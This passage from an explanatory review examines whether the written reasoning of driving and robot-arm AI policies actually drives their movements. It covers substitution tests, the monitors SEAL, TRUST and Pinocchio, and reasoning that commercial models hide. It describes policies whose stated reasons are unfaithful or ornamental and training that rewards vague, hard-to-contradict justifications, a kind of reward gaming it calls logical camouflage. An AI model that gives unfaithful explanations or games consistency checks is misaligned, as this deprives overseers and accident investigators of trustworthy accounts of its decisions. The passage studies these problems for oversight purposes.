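The endpoint works well for a turn at a junction, where left and right turns end many meters apart, but badly for a brief nudge. If a car moves 0.6 meters left to pass a parked truck, returns to its lane and finishes 5 centimeters to the right of its original line, the test counts a contradiction even though the car's text was accurate. Bends cause a similar problem, because a car that nudges left on a road curving to the right will still end up on the right. Many of Alpamayo's sideways decisions are brief nudges, so left and right endpoints could be close together even if the car did exactly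 what it wrote.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, used a different measure to count sideways maneuvers in another set of driving models. They took the largest sideways displacement at any point on the path:

$$d = \max_t |\ell_t|$$

where $\ell_t$ is the car's sideways position at time $t$. A path counted as a maneuver if $d$ reached a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 meters. This would detect the nudge around the truck, but it ignores whether the car went left or right, and a bend in the road could still trigger it. A fairer test for Alpamayo would measure how far the car is to the left or right of the lane's center as it passes the object in its text. Without such a test, 71 out of 155 is weak evidence that the model ignores its stated direction, although the example of the missing truck shows that its text and path can disagree.

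AutoVLA's 93% doesn't show that its text steers the car either, because changing the decision in that text hardly changed the car's path. The model also receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which it can use both to write "left" and, separately, to plan the turn.

### Four tests of Alpamayo 1.5

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, gave Alpamayo 1.5 five contradictory explanations of one scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light. In one, a pedestrian was approaching, and in another, the light had turned red and the car had to brake immediately. The other three called for the car to accelerate, turn left or turn right. The five planned paths stayed close together, even when the researchers hid the camera images and the record of the car's recent motion. OpenREAD, another driving model, also ignored the explanations while it had the images,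 but its paths began to spread out once they were hidden. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the written reasons are "ornamental".

Manalu and colleagues' edits had changed Alpamayo 1.5's path, and two other groups found that text could also change its speed. In *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) placed the model on an empty simulated street and replaced its reasons with text about braking for a pedestrian or a car. The model then planned to travel 0.35 to 0.39 meters less over the next two seconds. With text about accelerating, it planned to travel 0.08 meters more. Reinserting the model's own text by the same method did not change its plans at all, so the method itself wasn't slowing the car.

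Karnik and colleagues describe a junction where Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. The car was turning left, and its signal was a yellow arrow. When the researchers replaced this text with text that gave the correct signal, the model planned to slow down. The average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the model's six sampled paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 meters.

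The same group counted statements about braking in 300 difficult simulated drives. When their monitor steered the text, the number of these statements rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed lost after them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 meters per second. The loss per statement therefore grew by about 27%, whereas it should have fallen if the car had not braked after the extra statements. The car's average excess over the recorded speed also fell, from 2.57 to 2.27 meters per second. This suggests that the monitor changed at least some of the driving, and did not only add statements at moments when the car would have braked anyway, which would also have raised both totals.

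Chembu and colleagues' result is the weakest of the four as evidence about Alpamayo 1.5 in general. It comes from one scene, and they judged the effect by whether the plotted paths spread apart. A difference of 0.4 meters after two seconds, like the one Nguyen and colleagues measured, would be hard to see on a path tens of meters long. Chembu and colleagues' new text may also never have reached the part of Alpamayo that plans the path. That part uses numbers computed from the text, so new words can have an effect only if the software recomputes those numbers, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Without that step, the paths would have bunched together as they did, whatever else the researchers hid.

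Unfamiliar data could have affected the results too. The scene came from nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with different cameras from those in Alpamayo's training data. Nguyen and colleagues' simulator was also unfamiliar to the model, but they think this made the text more influential because the model understood the images less well, so they treat their figures as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues still found an effect using NVIDIA's own driving data, which the model takes in its native format, so unfamiliar images can't be the whole reason that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to text.

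Nguyen and colleagues also tested what happens when the text contradicts the image, by placing an obstacle on the simulated road and inserting text that said the road was clear. With its own text, the car had always stopped. With the inserted text, it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the inserted text had no effect. The text had more influence when the other inputs gave the model less useful information. The same was true for OpenREAD when its cameras were hidden and for DeepThinkVLA when its instruction was wrong.

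### Reacting to text without using its meaning

A model can respond strongly to its text without using what the text means. Nguyen and colleagues found a trace that made ORION slow down and inserted it at every step of a drive. On average, the model planned to travel 0.437 meters less over the next three seconds. When they shuffled the words at random, destroying the meaning, the reduction was still 0.429 meters. When they replaced the trace with the word "depicts" repeated many times, it was 0.846 meters. From the first test alone, an experimenter might have concluded that ORION was following its reasons.

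Even so, ORION's text usually matched its driving. The two agreed on whether to speed up, slow down or hold speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. Agreement was often lower for Alpamayo 1.5, and only 13% at medium range from a stopped car, although its text influenced its driving more. This is partly because Alpamayo tended to brake early, so it was still writing that it should slow down when it was already crawling. ORION is close to the car imagined earlier, whose network uses the camera image once to write and again to steer, and its log would look very convincing to an investigator.

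Oh and Lee found a related problem in models that choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They trained some of these models to write about how an accident could have been avoided. In videos with no accident, the trained models chose to stop or slow down 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 12% to 25% for models without this training. Inserting harmless text made the trained models more cautious than inserting text about hazards did. Writing about accidents changed the models' decisions, but the change did not depend on whether there was any danger.

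### Why similar effects can look large or small

Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and driving weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call it strong in Alpamayo 1.5. One group found that changing the decision moved the path by 0.48 to 0.64 meters on average, and the other found that text about braking reduced the distance traveled over the next two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 meters. These figures aren't directly comparable, but they differ by less than a factor of two, a smaller gap than "weak" and "strong" suggest.

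The groups divided their results by different things. Manalu and colleagues compared the effect of the text with the effect of blanking the cameras, which is very large. Nguyen and colleagues used Cohen's $d$, which divides the average effect by how much it varies:

$$d = \frac{\text{average change}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

For the text about a car, the average was −0.391 meters and $d$ was −1.04, so the standard deviation was about 0.38 meters. By convention, a $d$ beyond 0.8 in either direction is large. A large $d$ means that the effect is consistent relative to its variation, which can be true even if the car doesn't move far. To decide whether the text matters for safety, an engineer also needs the distance in meters and the distance to the nearest obstacle.

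The results also depend on whether the car carries out its plans. Manalu and colleagues used an open-loop test, in which the model plans a path from recorded images and the software measures the path without driving it. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car and the model plans again from its new position. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted the text about a car at every step of a closed-loop drive, a reduction of 0.39 meters per plan added up. The car was 2.1 meters behind its normal position after two seconds and 20.1 meters behind after 5.9 seconds. Each new plan started from a lower speed than the one before. An open-loop test can therefore miss the effect of an error in the text that would change the whole drive if repeated.

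With a robot arm, closed-loop scoring can have the opposite effect. DeepThinkVLA plans again after every ten movements, so if altered text makes it close its gripper too early, it may reopen the gripper and still finish the task. This could explain why Karnik and colleagues saw no clear change in success when they changed about a fifth of the gripper commands. Task success is the right measure of whether the robot still works, but the individual commands are better evidence of why the gripper closed at a particular moment.

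A result for one version of a model may not apply to the next. In Nguyen and colleagues' open-loop tests, the text had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1. They attribute the difference to the newer model's reinforcement learning, which the released version of R1 did not have. That may be right, but they also report that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger underlying model and more training data. Manalu and colleagues, by contrast, describe the extra training as the only difference between the two models. A company that relies on these traces to explain its cars' behavior would need to repeat the tests after each update, using its own cameras and roads.

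## Checking and correcting written reasons

To handle disagreements between a robot's text and its movements, researchers have tried changing the movement, changing the text, and retraining the policy so that the two disagree less often.

| Method | What it changes | When | What does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | The choice of movement | Before the robot moves | GPT-4o, using simulated outcomes |
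| TRUST | The words of the reasoning trace | While the policy writes | A model trained on labeled traces |
| Pinocchio | The policy's weights | During training | A model trained on labeled links between scene, text and path |

### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

SEAL is Wu and colleagues' remedy for cases like the arm that wrote about the soup and grasped the cream cheese. It doesn't retrain the policy. Each time the policy writes a new subgoal, SEAL goes through three steps:

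1. The policy generates ten candidate action sequences, which differ because it chooses its movements partly at random.
2. Ten copies of the simulator each carry out one candidate, up to the point where the policy would stop to write again.
3. GPT-4o receives the subgoal, an image from the start of the task and images from the end of a candidate. It judges whether the robot has achieved the subgoal, and the robot uses the first candidate that passes.

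The table gives success rates for a policy trained on the largest of the study's three datasets, with 50 trials per task.

| Test | Policy alone | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or swapped | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |

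The ten task scores behind the 89% figure average 91%, so the gain on familiar tasks is probably closer to six points than eight. The other gains are large enough that a similar error wouldn't matter.

SEAL can choose only among movements that the policy already produces. For one new combination, putting the cream cheese and the tomato sauce in the basket, it raised success from 30% to 82%. For another, the milk and the butter, success rose only from 0% to 4%. If each candidate independently has a probability $p$ of achieving the subgoal, the chance that at least one of the ten achieves it is

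$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which is 97% when $p$ is 0.3, but only 18% when $p$ is 0.02.

SEAL's predicted outcomes also always matched the actual ones in the tests. Once GPT-4o accepts a candidate, the software sets every copy of the simulator to the state in which that candidate ended, and the task continues from there. In a real kitchen, a soup can might slip in a way that no simulator predicted. Wu and colleagues suggest using a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the workplace, but they did not test either.

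Timing would also be harder on a real robot. With ten candidates, the average time was 347 milliseconds per step of movement, but each GPT-4o query took seven to ten seconds. Waiting doesn't matter in simulation, but a real robot would probably have to stand still before each subgoal. GPT-4o also made mistakes about whether the gripper was touching an object and about objects hidden behind others.

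SEAL makes the arm more likely to follow the policy's text, such as "pick up the soup", but it doesn't change how the policy computes each candidate movement. If nine candidates reach for the cream cheese and one reaches for the soup, SEAL runs the one that reaches for the soup. The text and the movement then agree, even though the policy still has a strong tendency to reach for the cream cheese. A decision record should keep the rejected candidates and GPT-4o's verdicts, because a log of only the final movement would not show that tendency.

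The text has some influence in SEAL, because GPT-4o would have accepted a different candidate if the subgoal had been different. For the same reason, SEAL will also carry out a wrong plan more reliably.

### Steering the text as the policy writes it

Karnik and colleagues used a monitor called TRUST to steer Alpamayo 1.5 and DeepThinkVLA toward more accurate text. To build it, they had each policy write six traces per scene and kept the scenes in which the traces contradicted one another. Claude Opus 5 judged each trace correct, incorrect or unclear, and the team dropped the unclear ones. A correct trace had to describe the scene accurately and propose a suitable action.

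With about 49,000 labeled driving traces and 47,000 for the robot arm, they trained a separate network for each policy, called a value model. It receives the camera images and the trace so far, and estimates the probability that the finished trace will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST takes the policy's ten most likely next tokens and changes their probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\beta G (v_i - \bar{v})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_j\, e^{\beta G (v_j - \bar{v})}}$$

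Here $p_i$ is the probability that the policy gives token $i$, and $q_i$ is its new probability. The score $v_i$ is the value model's estimate, in log-odds, for the text with that token added, $\bar{v}$ is the average score of the ten tokens, and $\beta$ is the strength of the steering. The switch $G$ is 1 when the estimate is below the threshold and 0 otherwise, so TRUST doesn't reweight the tokens while the text seems to be going well. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

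Suppose a car is waiting at a yellow arrow and the policy has written "the arrow is". For simplicity, suppose the only candidates are "green", with a probability of 80% and a score of −0.1, and "yellow", with a probability of 20% and a score of 0.1. The driving tests used a $\beta$ of 15, so TRUST multiplies the probability of "green" by $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22, and that of "yellow" by $e^{1.5}$, or 4.5. After rescaling, "yellow" has a probability of 83%.

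On 730 driving traces that the value model had not trained on, steering raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76.1% of the incorrect traces and introduced errors into 5.6% of the correct ones. Writing four complete traces and keeping the one with the highest score took about as long and reached 85.9%. TRUST can also flag traces without changing them. It flagged 86.4% of the incorrect traces, but about 27% of the traces it flagged were correct.

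A model that judges text can share the policy's mistakes. Each value model belongs to the same family as the policy's underlying model and receives the same images, so both might place a distant van in the wrong lane. The labels could contain the same error, and the judge's instructions list lane assignment as the most common source of mistakes. Claude Opus 5 appears to have supplied both the training labels and the final scores. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged a random subset of 100 scenes instead, steering still raised the share of correct traces from 67.8% to 79.5%. About one trace in five was judged wrong even after steering.

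### Fewer collisions, but on which drives?

Karnik and colleagues then ran Alpamayo 1.5 through 888 simulated drives. They also reported results for the 300 harder drives, on which the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 meters from the recorded path. TRUST cut the collision rate on these drives from 15.33% to 10.67%, a relative reduction of 30.4%. Converting the published percentages into numbers of drives also gives the result for the 588 easier drives.

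| Drives | Collisions, unsteered | Collisions with TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hard drives | 46 | 32 |
| Other 588 drives | 98 | 104 |
| All 888 drives | 144 | 136 |

The overall difference is not statistically significant, and the six extra collisions on the easier drives could easily be due to chance. On the hard drives, close encounters without a collision rose from 15 to 18, which could also be due to chance.

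The way the team chose the hard drives probably exaggerates the benefit. The team picked each drive because the unsteered car had done badly on it once. The policy's output is partly random, so a second unsteered run would probably go better on average. The best-of-four method still had 46 collisions on the same 300 drives, which suggests that the choice of drives doesn't explain the whole reduction. But best-of-four did reduce the car's largest distance from the recorded path, from an average of 67.3 meters to 61.7, and TRUST reduced it to 59.6. A second unsteered run would show how much of both improvements would have happened anyway.

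TRUST also slows the policy down. Each planning step takes about 2.3 seconds, about one second (81%) longer than without steering. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 meters in that extra second.

### Better text and the same gripper

For DeepThinkVLA, steering raised the share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct action choices from 68.8% to 85.9%. But task success over 1,509 simulated attempts went from 78.9% to 78.3%. Steering clearly affected the arm, since it turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

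This fits the substitution tests, in which the text's claims about the grasp had little effect on the same policy. Trinh and colleagues found that the names of objects affected it more. TRUST could do little to improve the names, because 94.4% of the policy's claims about object identity were already correct.

Corrected text could be worse for an operator than the original. In one example, the gripper was empty, but the policy generated text stating that it was holding a moka pot and intended to put it on the stove. TRUST changed the text to describe the gripper as above the pot and about to grasp it. If the arm had gone to the stove anyway, the original text would have been the better clue to what went wrong. Logs should therefore mark steered passages and, where possible, include the text the policy would have generated without steering.

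With Alpamayo 1.5, the corrected text is more plausibly part of the explanation, because the car responded to it. But TRUST estimates only whether the text describes the road correctly, and a correct description can still be an unfaithful account of why the car braked.

### Rewarding consistency during training

Foutter and colleagues first examined whether training that improves driving also improves the written reasons. They used 200 samples to compare an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the text had changed and whether it matched the scene. The later version often planned a path closer to the human driver's even when its text was no better or was worse, but sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the text had improved. With 200 samples divided among several categories, the study can't establish how closely driving and text quality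 are linked, and Foutter and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

They then built Pinocchio, the critic that checks the five links from the scene, through the description, justification and decision, to the planned path. Its training data consisted of 40,000 records in four equal groups:

- scenes with explanations that Gemini had written to fit a human driver's path
- text and paths from a driving policy
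- records in which one part came from a different scene
- records in which Gemini had deliberately introduced one contradiction

Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled every link as consistent or inconsistent. On 100 traces that four people also labeled, it agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio, a much smaller model, learned to predict these labels. On 250 held-out examples, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases, was 87% overall. It was best at checking whether the decision followed from the justification (94%) and worst at checking whether the justification followed from the scene (78%).

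During reinforcement learning, the driving policy writes 16 answers for each scene, and the training strengthens those that score above the group's average. The score is

$$r = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{e=1}^{5}\log P_e + r_{\text{format}}$$

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance in meters between the planned path and the human driver's path. $P_e$ is Pinocchio's estimated probability that link $e$ is consistent, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a correctly formatted answer and −10 otherwise.

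Because of the logarithms, a single bad link lowers the score sharply. If Pinocchio assigns all five links a probability of 0.9, they contribute −0.5 to the score. If one link's probability falls to 0.01, they contribute −5.0. This drop lowers the policy's score as much as planning a path 4.5 meters further from the human driver's.

Foutter and colleagues used different rewards to train other versions of the policy on American driving scenes, then tested them all on about 20,000 German ones. Gemini judged the consistency.

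| Reward | Average path error | All links consistent | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Text that makes the policy surer of its own path | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Own text supports the path better than swapped text | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Agreement with a reference answer | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
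| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Compared with training for path accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 18 points and increased the path error by 15 centimeters, or about 4%, which seems modest. But a reward for agreement with a reference answer, which came from an off-the-shelf model, raised consistency by 14 points. It also kept the description true to the scene more often than Pinocchio did (76.9% against 69.2%). Pinocchio was better at matching the path to the text, where the critic was also more accurate.

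The swapped-text reward is the closest of these to an intervention test. It compares the probability of the policy's path given the policy's own text with its probability given text that calls for a different maneuver. Consistency barely improved, but it doesn't measure whether the policy uses its text, so the reward may still have had that effect.

Gemini wrote the explanations the policy first learned from, labeled Pinocchio's training data and scored the results. If Gemini tends to miss a certain kind of contradiction, Pinocchio will probably learn to miss it too, the policy will receive no penalty for it, and the final scores won't show it. The 61.4% figure would be more convincing if the four human annotators had evaluated the policies.

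### Sixty-six painted hazards

Foutter and colleagues expected consistent reasoning to help most in rare situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini edit a hazard into each, such as a fire, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text identified the hazard and proposed a sensible response, whether the path changed sensibly, and whether the text and path fitted each other and the hazard.

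| Planner | Text responded | Path responded | Both fitted the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for agreement with a reference | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for path accuracy only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The best joint score was 7.6%, or five of 66 scenes, and the other planners scored three scenes each. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, which is arithmetically correct but based on a difference of two scenes.

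The separate columns cast more doubt on the link between text and path. The Pinocchio planner's text responded properly in 12 scenes and its path in 21. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would still be expected to coincide in

$$\frac{12 \times 21}{66} \approx 3.8$$

scenes, which is close to the five that passed the joint test. In at least nine scenes, the path responded sensibly although the text had not properly identified the hazard. The image may have changed the path directly in those cases, without any help from the written reason.

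None of the planners had trained on AI-generated images, so low scores are not surprising. Foutter and colleagues present the results as a rough indication of how well the planners reason in unfamiliar conditions, not as a measure of driving ability.

### Learning to sound consistent

A policy rewarded for consistency can earn the reward by following its reasons or by writing reasons that are hard to contradict. Gemini's labeling instructions allowed the second approach, because a vague justification that made no specific claim about the car's motion counted as consistent with the path. "Proceed with care given the traffic" would pass with almost any path, while "slow to a stop before the crossing" could fail. Pinocchio learned from these labels, so the policy may have learned that vague text is safer.

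There is no direct evidence that training made the justifications less specific, and the examples in the paper are fairly specific. A simple check would be to count how many justifications make a claim that could be checked against the path, before and after training. If that number fell, part of the rise from 59.1% to 71.1% in the last column of the training results would come from less specific justifications.

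Training has already produced similar shortcuts in language models outside robotics. *CLARity* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on law and medical exam questions, using a smaller model to check that the reasoning matched the answer. Without a first stage that rewarded separate reasoning about each option, the answers became much shorter and more superficial, because the checker accepted simple text more easily. The checker's ability matters a great deal, since a model with 7 billion parameters detected 94% of the inconsistencies, while models with 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion detected 40% and 21%.

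Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found a different shortcut. They trained a model to answer questions about images and rewarded it only when its answer was correct and matched its reasoning, which helped keep the two consistent. But when the training also included a mixture of helpful and misleading hints, the model tended to follow the helpful hints, which earned the full reward, and didn't learn to tell good hints from bad ones. Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and state that they don't test whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal process.

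The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term "logical camouflage" for steps that look sound to a reward model but have no functional connection to the answer. A second survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), says that a reward model can score plausible but unfaithful explanations highly because it has no access to what caused the answer. Pinocchio also lacks this access, because it receives the scene, the text and the path but none of the computation that connects them.

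Rewards that tie text to driving may also make a model worse at answering questions about causes. Chembu and colleagues compared two driving models built on the same language model and found a nine-point difference in how well they answered such questions. They attribute the whole difference to the rewards, with the most damage coming from those that linked reasoning to familiar paths and the least from those that graded answers separately from driving. Two models are too few to rule out other differences in training, but the result is a reason to test understanding as well as consistency.

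Training can change what a policy writes without making it better at using the evidence. Oh and Lee's models became more cautious from writing about accidents, and the extra caution persisted through further reinforcement learning. But hiding the cause of an accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding something irrelevant.

Foutter and colleagues concede that text can be consistent with the path without producing it. They also warn that Gemini's labeling errors pass into the reward, and that both people and Gemini found it hard to judge whether a justification followed from the scene. Their driving tests were all open-loop, so they did not test how the car handles the consequences of its own plans.

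Overwriting the written decision, as in the fallen-tree example, would test more directly what the training achieved. The test would need both the planner trained with Pinocchio and the one trained only for path accuracy. If the Pinocchio planner followed the new text more often, training would have strengthened the text's effect on the path. If neither planner followed it, the higher consistency score would mostly reflect better-matched wording.

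## Reasoning that never reaches the record

A tester needs text to read and edit in order to overwrite a written decision and see whether the car follows the new one. Robot developers often don't have that text. Some rent a planner from a company that hides the model's reasoning, and others use a policy that reasons in numbers without producing any text.

### What commercial models return

Mobipick's planner, o3, generates hidden reasoning before each call, and developers can get only a summary of it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* attributes this limit to safety. OpenAI's current guide describes the same arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers have to request the summary; otherwise they receive the model's output and a count of the hidden tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

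Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns a Claude model's raw reasoning. On newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, even a summary of it is off by default, so the developer receives an empty text field and a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Anthropic's coding tool to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text.

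Google's Gemini models also return only the final output unless the developer turns on summaries, according to Google's *Gemini が考えています*. Google says the encrypted signature is always present but the summary can be empty, for example when the model reasons in an internal image format that has no text summary. Google Cloud lists Gemini Robotics ER 2 among the models whose amount of thinking developers can adjust.

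| Provider | Readable by default | Readable on request | Stored but unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Token count | Summary | Reasoning items |
| Anthropic, newer models | Token count | Summary | Encrypted full reasoning |
| Google | Final output | Summary, sometimes empty | Encrypted reasoning state |

A summary of a model's reasoning is useful but hard to rely on. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. This summarizer has a better source than a narrator working from a robot's log, but it can still leave out a sentence an investigator needs, and nobody outside the company can check whether it has. In an OpenAI example, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary mentions adding "a hint of that charm" to the reply, but the reply states only that the capital is Paris.

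Summaries can also go missing. A developer on OpenAI's forum reported an o3 response with 12 empty summaries (*O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*). In another thread, a reply confirmed that one of the settings returned nothing on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (*'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*). Two threads are too few to show how common the problem is, but they are a good reason to check that summaries reach the log.

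Developers used to get the full reasoning from Claude Sonnet 3.7. For Claude 4, an older version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers who needed it to contact the sales team. Developers who need the full text today can run a model with public weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the model's raw reasoning and notes that the company's hosted models don't offer this. The full text would still be a stated reason, but researchers could edit it and measure what changed.

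### Asking the planner to report anyway

DFKI's `reflect` function logs some reasons without access to the hidden text. This may be harder with some newer models. Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several others might refuse a request to put their internal reasoning in the reply. It is unclear whether asking for a short statement of what the robot is about to do, and why, would count as such a request.

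These models can instead write progress updates between calls, telling the person watching what they have just found and what they will do next. The developer receives a summary of each update, usually a sentence or two. The model can skip updates, and it writes fewer of them at higher effort settings and in long chains of calls, so a robot on a long, difficult task might leave the fewest. With full summaries turned on, a progress update also looks the same as a summary of the reasoning.

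Adding a required "reason" field to the `act` function is probably a better way to get a reason for every movement than forcing a `reflect` call beforehand. A strict schema would then prevent the planner from moving the robot without giving a reason, although the reason could still be false. The newest Claude models, apart from Haiku 5.5, reject forced calls. Older models that accept them start the response with the call and skip the thinking beforehand, so they would write their reasons without having reasoned first.

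### Rerunning a decision with hidden parts

Hidden reasoning can also affect later decisions. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 normally drop it when the user sends a new message, but GPT-5.6 models keep it available. A planner's choice could therefore depend on reasoning it wrote hours earlier that its operator could never read. The decision record should still store this reasoning in its encrypted form, because an accurate rerun needs it.

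Hidden reasoning complicates intervention tests. In the blind placement, an investigator might edit the first camera result so that table 2 looks crowded, then check whether the planner looks at the table again before putting the multimeter down. From GPT-6.2 onwards, editing an earlier result makes OpenAI's software drop all the hidden reasoning that follows it, so the test changes both the camera result and the reasoning. To separate their effects, the investigator could compare this run with one that has a harmless edit in the same place, such as an added blank line. Editing the latest state snapshot avoids the problem, since no reasoning follows it yet. OpenAI's software reports when it has removed reasoning, and the investigator should save that report with each rerun.

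Independent investigators have a harder time rerunning the model accurately. OpenAI removes reasoning items that come from another organization, and the encrypted reasoning of some Claude models, including Fable 5.2, works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. The most accurate rerun therefore has to happen in the account of the company whose robot caused the accident.

Developers also have less control over randomness. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and the request for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature other than the default. Without token probabilities, an investigator who wants to know whether "perceive" was a close second to "place" has to rerun the decision many times and count how often each is chosen. Developers can also change the effort setting partway through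 a conversation with some OpenAI models, but each response continues to report the original value, so the record needs to include the change itself.

A company that replaces its planner also loses the planner's hidden reasoning. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the successor to o3, but reasoning doesn't carry over between model families. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access to a retired model.

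### Reasoning in numbers

Some robot policies do their intermediate reasoning without producing any text. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that written steps are too coarse for controlling a robot. A step such as "pick up the cup" covers many short sequences of movement, so it gives little guidance on what the arm should do in the next half second. Words are also poor at describing exact shapes, positions and forces.

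Speed is another attraction. ECoT writes about 350 tokens at every time step, one after another. The policy built by Wu, Matsushima and Ota produces at most two "thoughts", each a list of numbers, before it plans 16 steps of movement. The steps are as follows:

1. The network processes the camera images and the instruction, and computes the first thought. It then computes the second, with the first as an input.
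2. An encoder compresses each thought into a code of 128 numbers. Training pushes these codes toward a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that they share a common format.
3. A decoder expands the codes again, and the network uses the result to generate all 16 steps, in four chunks of four.

Training minimizes the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fm}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{wae}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}}$$

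The first term is the error in the policy's movements, and the second measures how well the codes keep the thought's content and fit the common format. The third is the error in the movements that a second copy of the network produces from the same codes. Wu, Matsushima and Ota call this self-verification and describe the codes as "verifiable" because another model can use them to act.

No person can read the codes, so "verifiable" here does not mean what a safety inspector would mean by it. The second model is also hardly independent of the first, because its weights are a running average of the first model's weights. Each training step contributes 0.6% to that average, so the second model is roughly the first model as it was about 170 steps earlier. A misleading habit in the first would almost certainly be in the second too.

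The codes seem to help the robot. On LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the LIBERO tasks, the policy's average success rate was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, the widely used VLA it started from. Most of the gain came from tests that moved the objects (26.8% to 39.3%) or changed the task (24.8% to 37.1%). Removing the thoughts lowered success on both. On two real robots, the average share of subtasks completed was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with π0.5, though the first robot had only ten attempts per task.

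Wu, Matsushima and Ota offer plots instead of a readable trace. They use principal component analysis to reduce the codes to a few coordinates, so that each moment becomes a point and an episode becomes a path. In one test, a two-armed robot had to pick up a pair of green socks. The path differed depending on whether the socks were on the left or the right. When someone threw the socks from left to right partway through, the path started like the "left" one and ended near the "right" one. In another test, people tossed irrelevant objects into view, and the points stayed in one cluster until the green socks appeared.

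These plots indicate when the policy's internal state changed. An engineer could use one to check whether a robot had reacted to the moved socks before its arm turned. But the engineer has to supply the labels "left" and "right" by comparing the plot with the video, and a new kind of mistake would appear as an unlabeled point in an unfamiliar place. The plots also don't establish that the codes caused the turn. A more direct test would be to insert the codes from a "left" episode while the socks were on the right and see which way the arm went.

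Such tests need little storage. Two codes of 128 numbers take about one kilobyte at ordinary precision, and this robot queries its policy ten times a second, so the codes take up about 37 megabytes an hour. That is less than the storage needed to record one image every ten seconds under the ethical black box draft.

Other designs try to recover some text. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026), which Wu, Matsushima and Ota cite, has "verbalizable latent planning" in its title, meaning that software can turn the internal plan into words. This would make a log easier to search, but the translation could be fluent and wrong, so a decision record should keep the codes next to it.

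### Movements that have no words

Even a policy that writes excellent reasons stops writing before it moves. Many policies, including π0.5, generate movements by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a movement. During training, software mixes a recorded movement $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,a + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t = 1$ the mixture is pure noise, and as $t$ approaches 0 it becomes the recorded movement. The network learns the direction from the noise to the movement. On the robot, it starts with fresh noise and follows that direction in small steps.

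Suppose the hand approaches a milk carton from the left. Part of the reason may be the random noise used to generate the movement. An engineer could test this by rerunning the moment many times with fresh noise and counting how often the hand comes from the left, as one could with a planner's random choice of tokens. Saving the noise with each movement would let the engineer repeat the original run almost exactly, which a written description in the record could not do.

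The motors are easier to explain. A common controller computes the force at each joint from a formula:

$$u = K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

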